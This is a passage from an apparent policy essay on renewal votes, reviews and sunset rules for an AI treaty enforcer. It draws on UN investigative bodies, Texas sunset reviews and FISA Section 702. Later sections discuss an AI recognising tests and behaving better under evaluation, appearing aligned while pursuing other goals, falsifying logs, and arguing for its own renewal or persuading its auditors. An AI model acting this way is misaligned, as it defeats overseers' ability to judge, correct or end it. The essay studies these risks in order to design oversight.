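One party's refusal to renew usually makes other refusals more likely, because governments read the same reports, follow allies, trade votes and respond to pressure from the same powerful states. Requiring eight votes to renew looks close to ideal on these numbers, but they don't account for that influence.

At the OPCW's 2018 meeting, for example, opponents of the main decision proposed five amendments before the vote on it, and each amendment received between 19 and 23 votes. The same 18 states, including Russia, China, Iran and Syria, voted for all five. Fifteen of them then voted against the decision, and none of the other three voted for it. Some of these states may have shared an opinion, since all the amendments concerned the same decision. Either way, anyone who knew how Russia had voted could have predicted how most of the others voted.

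Suppose three of the ten parties always vote together and back a sound enforcer with probability 0.95. If they vote no, at most seven parties can vote yes, so the eight-vote rule cannot be met. The chance of renewal falls from 99% to 95%, which makes a mistaken lapse more than four times as likely. If renewal must be unanimous, its chance rises from 60% to 66%, because the three parties cast one joint vote that could block renewal instead of three separate ones.

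An enforcer's faults also tend to divide the parties. If it misreads a clause in favour of three of them, those three will probably defend it even if its rulings are bad. A violator and its allies will oppose a sound enforcer because it works. The UN lost both of its investigating bodies to this kind of opposition, at least according to the governments that wanted to keep them.

### The chemical weapons investigators in Syria

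The Security Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015 to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. The UN and the OPCW ran it together. The vote to create it was unanimous (UN News, 2017), and Russia and the United States both supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

The investigators blamed Syria's armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the jihadist group Islamic State for two others. Russia, the Syrian government's ally, disputed the findings against the Syrian forces. The Council renewed the mandate late in 2016. Uruguay's ambassador later recalled that the mechanism could not operate for six months and lost many experienced staff.

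In 2017 the United States tried to avoid another gap by calling a vote on 24 October, more than three weeks before the mandate expired. The investigators were due to report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun two days after the vote. Russia proposed waiting until 7 November so that members could read the report first. It lost a procedural vote on the delay by eight to four and then vetoed the renewal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

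Each side had a reasonable argument about the timing. Russia said members should judge an investigator's work before extending its mandate. Britain replied that making renewal depend on the report would politicize it, since a member could end the investigation over a conclusion it disliked. The report, published on 26 October, found Syria responsible for the attack.

The Council voted three more times before the mandate expired at midnight on 17 November.

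| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | United States: renew for one year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | United States: renew for one year, with revisions | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | Russian text, put forward by Bolivia | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November | Japan: extend for 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 |

A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia vetoed the American and Japanese proposals, and its own text fell short of nine votes. That text would have sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun and the Shayrat airbase. In it, the Council would also have expressed regret that there had been no site visits and no complete record of who had handled the evidence.

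Like Russia, China and Egypt wanted site visits, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. China noted that the investigators had cited security and the time elapsed as reasons for not visiting. Egypt had still voted for renewal in October because it thought the Council should decide on the mandate separately from the findings.

Japan's proposal would have kept the investigators at work for 30 days while the UN Secretary-General suggested changes to their methods. Russia had already said it would not support a brief technical extension, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). Sweden had told the Council in October that there were still 60 alleged chemical attacks to deal with.

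Seven months later, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 for a replacement. Their decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), required OPCW staff to identify perpetrators in cases the mechanism had not reported on, and it set no end date. When Russia, Iran, China and Syria tried to reverse it that November, they had to win a vote and lost heavily, according to a British ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2018). The opposition that had ended the first body could not end its successor because the default and the voting rule had both changed.

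By January 2026, the new investigators had issued five reports naming the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The January report found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*. The finding came more than nine years after the attack, and the gap in 2017 and 2018 explains only a small part of that delay.

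Russia never accepted the new arrangement. It argued in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (Russian Embassy in Nepal, 2018) that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of a body it had not set up or controlled. A majority can therefore replace an enforcer over a powerful state's objection but cannot make that state respect the new enforcer's rulings.

### The panel of experts on North Korea

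The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and a panel of experts began reporting on violations in 2009. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel needed regular renewal, which the Council granted unanimously for 14 years. The panel's eight experts always included one from each permanent member of the Council, and the panel delivered 20 reports (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*).

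By 2024 Russia was importing North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of the sanctions, and recent panel reports had mentioned this trade. Russia was thus voting on a body that was investigating Russia's conduct. It gave other reasons for its opposition, arguing that the sanctions were outdated and harmed ordinary North Koreans, and that the panel relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs.

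The United States circulated a draft renewal on 26 February, two months before the North Korea panel's mandate ended. It twice put later drafts under silence, a procedure in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. China and Russia objected both times, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Treating silence as consent saves time when nobody objects strongly, but it gives no protection against a member willing to object.

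On 28 March, 13 members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The panel stopped work on 30 April.

The Council committee that oversees the sanctions still exists and may gather evidence itself. But it works by consensus, so Russia or China can stop its chair from even requesting information. Some Western states suggested a new monitoring body under the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Japan and South Korea doubted that enough countries would support one, according to Green and colleagues.

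Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, instead set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN in October 2024. Neither China nor Russia belongs to it. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team's latest report, covers North Koreans working abroad and draws on open sources and information from the participating governments. The team notified 35 countries before publishing it, giving them a chance to respond.

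The report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, nearly all in China and Russia. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*, the team's members also asked the Security Council to restore the old panel, which suggests that they do not consider their team a full substitute. North Korea accused the team of fabricating the report, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026).

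The OPCW could take over an investigation with recognized authority because it already had a treaty, inspectors and a membership that could overrule a minority. The states monitoring North Korea had no such body to turn to, so they had to create one, and the accused governments could dismiss it as partisan. The parties to an AI enforcer's mandate could name a substitute before they need one.

### Ending an enforcer by doing nothing

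The mandates of the mechanism and the panel ended because the Council did not renew them, so no state had to persuade it to abolish either body. A resolution to close either one early would probably have failed. Russia still had to vote against renewal in public, because a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. It then had to defend its 2024 veto at a meeting of the General Assembly.

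A treaty could make obstruction even easier by letting the mandate lapse unless every party consents to renewal. Suppose all ten parties must consent in writing by 30 June, and one party that has broken the treaty expects a ruling in August. It tells the others that its lawyers are still studying the text, the deadline passes, and the enforcer loses its authority to rule. The violator hasn't voted against the enforcer or given a reason that the others could answer.

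Some institutions have stopped working in a similar way. The United States reported in January 2023 that Russia had not met with it in New START's commission since October 2021. The commission could do nothing without both countries. The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by refusing to agree to new judges.

If the mandate continued by default, the violator would need other parties to help end it. Russia ended the panel on North Korea's sanctions but could not end the sanctions themselves, because lifting them would have required a new resolution that the United States could veto. The snapback procedure in the Iran deal also made sanctions the default, so vetoing a resolution to keep them lifted would restore them.

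The sanctions also show the disadvantage of continuation. China told the Council that they "should not be set in stone or be indefinite" and had worsened conditions for North Koreans. China and Russia had proposed relief in 2021, but the Council had not adopted it. Even if the sanctions are doing more harm than good, a single permanent member can keep them in place.

### Testing the remedies

The ten-party example can cover both dangers. In the capture test, the enforcer is sound, but a violator and two allies always vote against it. Each of the other seven parties backs it with probability 0.95. In the removal test, the enforcer is faulty and favours three parties, which always support it. Each of the other seven wants to end it with probability 0.7. In both tests, the seven vote independently of one another.

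| Rule | Sound enforcer survives capture | Faulty enforcer ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ten votes to renew | 0% | Over 99.9% |
| Eight votes to renew | 0% | 97% |
| Six votes to renew | 96% | 65% |
| Six votes to end | Over 99% | 33% |
| Eight votes to end | Over 99.9% | 0% |

The rule that looked nearly ideal when all ten voted independently now fails the capture test completely, because three votes are enough to defeat it. Keeping the same threshold but reversing the default makes a faulty enforcer impossible to remove. Requiring six votes to renew gives the best balance in the table, but still leaves the parties with a faulty enforcer about a third of the time.

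A qualified majority without vetoes would have helped in the UN cases. Under an 80% rule, the North Korea panel would have survived with 13 votes out of 15. The American proposals on Syria would still have failed with 11, but Japan's 30-day extension would have just passed with 12. But the great powers insisted on a veto when they founded the UN, and they may demand one over an AI enforcer too. A majority rule also would not work for a treaty between two states, because neither can outvote the other.

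Another remedy is recusal, which bars a party under investigation from voting. The number of votes required must then fall, because if it stays at eight, barring the violator has the same effect as counting its vote against renewal. If it falls to seven of nine and the violator's two allies still vote no, all seven remaining parties must vote yes, which they do 70% of the time. If five of nine votes are enough, the enforcer's mandate is renewed more than 99% of the time.

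However, recusal makes a faulty enforcer more dangerous, because its accusations would bar its critics from voting. If it wrongly accuses four of the seven parties that it treats unfairly, only six parties may vote. Three of those always support it, and it needs four votes to continue, so the chance of removing it falls from 65% to 34%. The enforcer must therefore not decide who is barred. A court or a panel of human judges could do so after hearing the accused state, and only accusations made before a set date should count, so that nobody can invent one just before the vote.

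The history also suggests that a recusal rule barring only the target of an investigation would achieve little. Syria had no vote in the Security Council when Russia ended the chemical weapons mechanism, and North Korea had none in 2024, so such a rule would have saved neither body. A rule covering every state accused of helping the target would have barred Russia in 2024, but governments would fight over which states it covered. The UN Charter already requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but not when the Council votes on enforcement measures.

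OPCW members have taken away a violator's vote, but only after a long delay. In June 2018, Syria voted against letting the organisation name those responsible for attacks on its territory, even though investigators had already blamed its forces. The other members suspended some of its rights, including its vote, in 2021. They restored its voting rights in July 2026, citing a significant change in circumstances, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By then Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen and its successor was helping inspectors. Any bar on a party voting on an AI enforcer's renewal should likewise be temporary, with a clear way for the party to regain its vote.

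Short automatic extensions keep the enforcer running if the parties have not decided by the expiry date. The treaty must provide for them in advance. Japan's 30-day proposal needed the Council's approval, so Russia could veto it as easily as a full renewal. An automatic three-month extension would need no vote.

Extra time helps when parties are late, distracted or close to agreement. If ten parties vote independently and reach unanimity 60% of the time, at least one of three votes would be unanimous about 94% of the time, provided that each party reconsidered from the beginning before each vote. Extra time does little when a party has made up its mind. Russia opposed all three proposals that other countries wrote to extend the Syria mechanism, and it would probably have opposed a fourth.

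The extension also keeps a faulty enforcer running. At the rate of 16 units of harm a year used earlier to choose the term, a three-month extension would cause 4 units of harm, less than half the burden of a renewal. But if extensions can be repeated forever, the mandate continues by default. If everyone expects the mandate to end after the last extension, the exposed period moves to the end of that extension.

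The remedies work better together. For example, the treaty could require eight votes at the expiry date. If neither side reached eight, the treaty would extend the mandate once, for three months, and then require only six votes to renew it. The parties would have time to seek broad support, but a small group could not end the enforcer by waiting. In the capture test, the enforcer would survive 96% of the time, as it does under the six-vote rule, but it would also keep that rule's weakness in the removal test. Intelsat's members similarly lowered the support needed for some decisions after 60 days without agreement.

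Two rivals must still choose between a mandate that either can end by refusing to renew it and one that either can prolong by refusing to end it. A neutral third party with a deciding vote would avoid both problems, but rivals that could agree on such a party might have less need of an AI enforcer.

### Concessions in exchange for a vote

A party whose consent is essential can also threaten to withhold it unless the others pay, which economists call hold-up. Suppose another term of the enforcer is worth 60 to state A and 100 to state B, and both must consent. If they split the combined gain of 160 equally, each gets 80, so B pays A 20 for its vote even though A already wanted renewal.

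Now suppose A has already committed a violation that gained it 50, and it faces an expected sanction of 80 if the mandate continues. Renewal is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 to A and still 100 to B, so the combined gain is 80. If they split it equally, B pays A 60 and each ends up with 40. A gets 40 less from the renewal talks than if it had complied, but this is less than the 50 it gained from the violation. An expected sanction of 80 would normally deter A, but bargaining over renewal shifts half of that loss to B.

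A could also ask for an amnesty. If punishing A is worth nothing to B, dropping the sanction restores the combined gain to 160 and leaves both better off. B would be tempted to agree, but every future violator would then expect the same treatment. The parties could guard against this by forbidding any renewal deal that changes a pending case.

Requiring unanimity makes hold-up much easier. If eight of ten votes are enough, the other parties can refuse one party's demand and renew without it. To block renewal, at least three parties would have to act together, and each might be tempted to accept a smaller payment to leave the group.

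Before the Security Council voted on the North Korea panel in 2024, two members made demands. China wanted fewer reports and less frequent Council meetings. The United States accepted a longer reporting cycle and made the panel's midterm report confidential. Under the draft, the Council would also review whether the sanctions were still appropriate. According to Green and colleagues, the United States and its allies hoped that China would then press Russia not to use its veto, or at least support renewal, but China abstained.

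Russia asked for much more when it proposed that the sanctions themselves expire every year unless the Council renewed them, which would have let it end them with a later veto. China supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, but the United States would not accept it. Russia had tried to use the renewal of the investigators' temporary mandate to make the permanent sanctions temporary too. The parties to an AI enforcer's mandate would face the same danger if they kept the underlying treaty permanent but let a party demand changes to it at each renewal.

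It is hard to tell hold-up from a settled decision to end the enforcer. Green and colleagues describe Russia's proposal as apparently designed to fail, and many diplomats concluded that Moscow had planned the veto all along. Refusing a short extension is some evidence of a settled decision, because a party that sincerely wants better terms usually loses little from another month of talks. But such a party may also refuse in order to keep the pressure of the deadline on the others, so Russia's rejection of the 30-day extension in 2017 suggests a settled decision without proving it.

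Malta's ambassador told the Council in 2024 that members should discuss the sanctions separately from the panel's renewal. Parties to an agreement enforced by an AI could do this by voting first on renewal without changes, then negotiating amendments on a separate timetable. Most of the Council had supported renewing the panel unchanged, but Russia could still have blocked it, so separating the votes works best alongside a majority rule.

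Separate votes also have a drawback, because renewal may be the only leverage available to a state that an AI enforcer treats unfairly. If the other parties can renew the mandate without that state, they can ignore its complaint. The coffee exporters, for example, used renewal to win fairer quotas. The parties could allow demands that would change the rules for everyone, such as better evidence standards, and reject demands that would only help one state escape a ruling. Russia's 2017 text would have been hard to classify because the site visits Russia requested might have improved the investigation as well as delayed its findings about an ally.

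## Reviewing the AI enforcer before the vote

In the ten-party voting examples, governments could usually tell a sound enforcer from a faulty one. In practice, an AI enforcer might decide thousands of cases in a term, many on secret evidence, and most governments would know little beyond how it had treated them. A review before the vote would give them more information. The procedure has to draw on reviews of human agencies, and the numbers in the sampling examples are invented.

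### Questions and burden of proof

The parties should write the review's questions into the treaty before the enforcer has ruled on anything, because after the first rulings each government will know which questions suit it. Russia, for example, asked for site visits in Syria in 2017, after investigators had blamed its ally.

The parties could start from the list of questions Texas uses to review its state agencies. Since 1977 the state's Sunset Advisory Commission, now made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, has reviewed agencies before the dates when they would close unless renewed. The commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains that reviewers first ask whether the state still needs the agency. The law then lists 16 general questions, including whether the agency does anything that the law does not authorize, whether it could be less burdensome and still protect the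 public, and how it oversees any AI systems it uses. A treaty could adapt these and add two more, about how often the enforcer's rulings are wrong and whether it treats the parties alike.

The treaty should also assign the burden of proof. A review that finds too little evidence counts against renewal if supporters must show that the enforcer works, but in favour if critics must show that it is faulty. A sunset clause already requires supporters to act, so they should probably also bear the burden of proof in the first term, when the parties know least. But a party could then refuse inspectors access and complain at renewal that the evidence is thin, so gaps that a party has caused itself should not count against the enforcer.

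### Collecting the record

Reviewers need to see every ruling, the evidence behind it, any sanction that followed, and the cases the enforcer closed without a ruling. An enforcer may favour a state by dropping cases against it, and a list of rulings would not show this.

The enforcer should not be the only one keeping its record, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify logs. Each party could receive a sealed copy of every entry when the enforcer makes it. The banks and customs offices that carry out sanctions could also keep their own lists, and if the lists did not match, reviewers would know something was missing.

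Even a complete record contains nothing about violations the enforcer never noticed. The reviewers could estimate how many it misses by staging some, for example by arranging with one party to hide dummy missiles in a warehouse. If the enforcer finds 16 out of 20, its detection rate is about 80%, the value of p in the deterrence example. With so few trials, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

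### Re-examining a sample of rulings

Thousands of cases are too many for reviewers to redo, so they can draw some at random and ask people who took no part in the rulings to decide those cases again from the original evidence, without seeing the enforcer's answer.

If 5% of the decisions are wrong, examiners who review 60 random cases and recognize every error they see have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. If they recognize only four in five errors, the chance is about 91%.

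One error does not prove much, because even a good enforcer makes some mistakes. The parties need a pass mark and a sample large enough for that mark to separate a good enforcer from a poor one.

| Cases sampled | Errors needed to fail | Chance of failing if 2% are wrong | Chance of failing if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 60 | 4 | 3% | 35% |
| 300 | 11 | 4% | 89% |

If the parties review only 60 cases, they must either fail most good enforcers or pass most poor ones, but with 300 they can avoid both errors fairly well. They should set the pass mark in the treaty, because once the results were counted, each party would argue for the mark that gave the outcome it wanted.

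Rare faults are much harder to find. If 0.5% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 60 cases has only about a 26% chance of including an error, and reviewers would need roughly 600 cases for a 95% chance. A fault that affects only one kind of case can also be missed. Suppose the enforcer decides 2,000 cases and gets all 12 about one party's shipyards wrong. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of the 12 only about 31% of the time, so c, the probability that the review catches the fault in the formula for the term, is at most 0.31.

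Reviewers could raise that probability by dividing the cases by party and subject and drawing at least one from each group. This finds the shipyard fault at once, but only if someone thought to make shipyards a group. Reviewers should also let each party nominate some rulings, since the party that suffers from a fault is usually the first to notice it. They have to exclude nominated cases from the estimate of the overall error rate, because every party will choose cases it lost.

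Reviewers cannot find a fault by sampling past rulings if it has not yet affected any, as with a hidden instruction that takes effect only in a war. To look for such faults, they have to test the system on invented disputes. They could present a crisis that has never happened, or have an official try to talk the enforcer into exceeding its powers. They could also take an old case, swap the names of the two states, and check whether the ruling swaps as well.

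### Publication and repair

The review should finish early enough for the enforcer's operator to fix faults before the vote. The Texas commission's current cycle takes about 21 months. It posted the agencies' self-evaluations in September 2025, its staff will finish evaluating the agencies by January 2027, and the legislature will decide by June 2027. A slightly shorter schedule might suit an AI enforcer with a five-year mandate.

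| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–60 | Reviewers keep the record and make unannounced checks |
| 34–40 | Examiners redo the sampled cases and test the system |
| 41 | Reviewers publish their findings |
| 42–48 | The operator makes repairs, and reviewers test them |
| 50 | The parties vote |
| 60 | The mandate expires unless the parties have renewed it |

Reviewers must test repairs on new cases. If the operator trains the system on the cases it got wrong, the system may learn those answers and keep the underlying fault. A major repair can also introduce new faults, which is a reason to follow it with a short term.

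Every party should receive the findings in month 41, even if the reviewers have not finished. If the vote had to wait for a complete report, a party could end the enforcer by delaying the report until the mandate expired. The public version could leave out military secrets, but the governments that vote need the full text.

### What sunset reviews have changed in Texas

By 2023 Texas had abolished 95 agencies through sunset reviews, 42 of them outright, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* The total has since reached 96 agencies and programmes in 603 reviews, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The state closed 42 outright, about 7% of the reviews, and moved or merged the work of the other 54. In 2025, for example, the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to continue it. The Sunset commission's review had found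 the agency passive and without a clear vision for its future. The state's licensing department now runs the lottery.

Reviews have more often led to changes in an agency than to its abolition. The commission reports that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. That figure is evidence that an approaching expiry date gets lawmakers to act on a review, but it comes from the commission itself. Ten of the twelve commissioners are also legislators, so they can avoid recommending what their colleagues would reject. The figure also doesn't show whether agencies worked better after the laws passed.

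Between 1976 and 1982, all fifty state legislatures considered sunset laws. Several states that passed one later repealed or suspended it, because reviews took a lot of staff time and closed few agencies. Texas has kept about 30 staff for its reviews and staggers them, covering an average of 22 agencies every two years. But its legislature has still missed deadlines for reasons unrelated to an agency's performance. In 2009 it adjourned without renewing several agencies, including the transportation department, and the governor had to call a special session.

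Under the Texas model, the commission does not examine individual complaints or cases, and it may not even accept documents with details about them. This protects pending cases from political pressure, but it would leave a gap in the review of an AI enforcer, whose faults would mostly show up in its individual rulings. The parties therefore need a separate panel to re-examine closed cases. That panel should report errors to an appeal body, which would decide whether to cancel a sanction. Otherwise, every government that had lost a case would treat the review as a second trial.

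### What renewals of Section 702 have changed

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let intelligence agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collected messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI could search for the Americans' messages without a warrant. Congress passed the section in 2008 with an automatic repeal date and set a new date at each renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, Congress has generally used the renewals to change the law.

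The changes did not always affect what the agencies did. From 2018 to 2024, the law required the FBI to obtain a warrant before reading Americans' data in some criminal investigations. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center for Justice, wrote that the FBI never complied. The Brennan Center notes that in March 2022 the government reported more than 278,000 improper searches of FISA data.

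The 2024 renewal went further, making 56 changes by its supporters' count, according to CyberScoop. The Justice Department's inspector general put the FBI's recorded compliance at 98.6% for the year to April 2025, and a March 2026 government fact sheet put it at 98.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

Eight days before the date on that fact sheet, the court that supervises the programme reportedly objected to filters analysts used to reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The agencies did not log this filtering as searches, so they could leave it out of audits and yearly counts, according to *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical article in Homeland Security Newswire. The ruling is still secret, so these details come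 from press reports.

Reviewers can overestimate compliance when violations go unrecorded. Suppose staff log 1,000 searches, of which 989 are proper, for a compliance rate of 98.9%. If they also make 200 improper searches that they never log, the true rate is about 82%. Even a perfectly random sample of the log would miss all 200. An AI enforcer's reviewers would make the same mistake if they sampled only what the enforcer itself recorded as a decision.

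The law also gave the government until 13 September 2026 to publish the ruling or a summary. In late October two senators complained that the government had done neither, even though Congress was debating renewal. A treaty should give the power to publish to the reviewers rather than to the enforcer's operator or to governments that want its mandate renewed.

Deadlines have also limited what Congress could change. During the 2024 renewal, a narrow warrant requirement failed in the Senate by 42 votes to 50. EPIC, a privacy group, blames the defeat on fear of the approaching expiry and pressure from the White House in *FISA Section 702*. Marquis (2025) explains in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* that the Speaker of the House had already shortened the renewal to two years to win votes, after earlier cycles of more than five. This gave reformers an earlier chance to try again.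 Time for repair before the vote matters partly because legislators are reluctant to amend anything with only days left.

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. In April the House had passed a three-year renewal that would have added monthly reviews of FBI searches for Americans, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Short extensions had kept the law in force in the meantime. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026) reported in *FISA* that Republicans and Democrats were close to agreeing on another extension when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no demonstrated national security experience, as acting intelligence director. Democrats then withdrew their support, and the House rejected the extension by 218 votes to 198.

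Surveillance continued after the law lapsed because the court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law lets such an approval run its course. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. A company that refuses to hand over data risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November the new intelligence director testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. By mid-November, Congress had still not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

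The renewals gave Congress regular occasions to tighten the rules, and the 2024 changes may have improved the FBI's conduct. But the last extension failed over an appointment unrelated to how the agencies had used their powers. A government could also refuse to renew an AI enforcer over an unrelated quarrel, even after an excellent review. The treaty could require any party that votes against renewal to answer the review's findings in writing. A determined government could still vote no, but other parties could challenge its reasons more easily.

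### Tests that the enforcer recognizes

An AI system may behave better in a test, as human officials often do when they know an inspector is coming. It may recognize the test even if nobody has told it, because invented cases tend to differ from real ones. They may be tidier, for instance, or involve states that do not exist. In 2026, developers' system cards (the reports they publish with new models) and outside evaluators' reports described models that sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. A model might also recognize a test without writing this down. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses a more serious possibility from earlier research, that a model could appear to share its developers' goals during evaluation and pursue other goals once it is in use.

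Suppose an enforcer gets 5% of real cases wrong but recognizes nine out of ten tests and makes no errors on those. In 200 invented disputes, reviewers would find one error on average instead of ten, and would estimate the error rate at 0.5%. Adding more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

Re-examining a random sample of real rulings avoids this problem because nothing marks those cases as tests when the enforcer decides them. Reviewers can also compare error rates between the real cases and the test cases. If the enforcer gets 5% of the sampled real cases wrong but only 0.5% of the test cases, the test cases may have been too easy, or the system may have recognized them. In either case, the parties should not rely on the test.

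If the enforcer can learn that examiners will draw cases only from the first 40 months, it could behave well during that period and change in month 41. Reviewers should keep sampling cases until the mandate expires, without disclosing the sampling dates. They could also add invented disputes to the enforcer's ordinary work, using altered copies of real evidence so that the enforcer could not easily distinguish them from real disputes. Someone would have to intercept the rulings on these disputes before a real state was sanctioned for an invented offence. The parties would also have to agree in advance to let reviewers give the enforcer false evidence, which governments may find hard to accept because the enforcer can punish them.

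### An enforcer that argues for its own renewal

During a review, the parties would need to talk to the enforcer so that it could explain its rulings. It might use those conversations to argue for another term because it had learned to protect its own position, or because its operator wanted to keep the contract. Even without such an aim, it could sway the parties toward renewal by giving persuasive answers to questions about its work.

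The best evidence on how persuasive the enforcer might be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), released in June 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and two other universities. The study's four experiments involved 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they had been talking to. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

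The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000 as well as smaller bonuses. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The effects below are shifts in agreement compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

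| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

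The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how far people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner gave them false information.

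These results suggest several rules for the months before a vote. The enforcer should answer questions in writing and within a word limit, and independent staff should check every factual claim in its answers before the voters read them. A critic should be able to reply at the same length. The participants heard only one side in each conversation, so the study does not show how well an AI would do against an informed opponent.

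The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A gap between the enforcer's last submission and the vote would therefore help, but the study doesn't show how long it should be, because nobody measured the effect a few weeks after the conversations. The effect of sound arguments may fade too, so voters should have the written findings in front of them when they decide.

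In the ten-party example, each party has a 30% chance of supporting the faulty enforcer, so if it needs six votes, it survives only about 5% of the time. In the study, 48% of the people who opposed a position before talking to the AI supported it afterwards. If the enforcer persuaded its opponents at that rate, each party's chance of supporting it would rise to about 64%, and it would survive about 72% of the time.

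Ministers would probably be harder to sway than paid volunteers discussing policies with little at stake. They have staff, know their country's interests, and would hear from the enforcer's critics, so the example is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But the enforcer would also have dealt for years with the governments it wanted to persuade, and the study did not test repeated conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar danger, that an AI system with harmful aims could influence the people who audit it.

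### When the voters' advisers are AI systems

A minister who distrusts the enforcer's account may ask another AI system to check it. That system could read every ruling, spot patterns that human staff would miss, and respond as quickly as the enforcer does. But it could also share the enforcer's faults, particularly if both came from the same developer or were trained on similar data.

Suppose each government's AI adviser has a 30% chance of missing a fault. If three governments use advisers that fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is less than 3%. If all three rely on the same model, that chance could be as high as 30%, and the governments might take the advisers' agreement as confirmation that there is no fault. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. A company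 that supplied both the enforcer and the advisers would have an interest in getting the enforcer's mandate renewed.

Governments could reduce these risks by using advisers from different developers and barring them from communicating with the enforcer outside the official record. Reviewers could also test the advisers by planting known faults in a copy of the record and seeing which ones each adviser reports. Two rival states would probably insist on separate advisers anyway. Smaller parties might have no system of their own and depend on an ally's, which would make their votes less independent than they looked.

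Rost argues that oversight has always relied on supervisors having roughly the same mental ability as those who hold power. Legislatures can delegate to a central bank because they can monitor it, judge its results and take the power back. Rost expects that if an AI system became far more capable than its supervisors, checks that used to be independent would weaken together, because each depends on people's ability to understand what the system does.

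Case-by-case review can delay that problem, because people can check whether a warehouse contained missiles without following the enforcer's reasoning. Human examiners should therefore decide some of the cases in every sample from the raw evidence, without AI help. If examiners can no longer do this for some type of case, such as a dispute over what a rival's software was designed to do, the parties should consider removing that type from the enforcer's mandate at renewal.

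## Making the authority lapse in software and hardware

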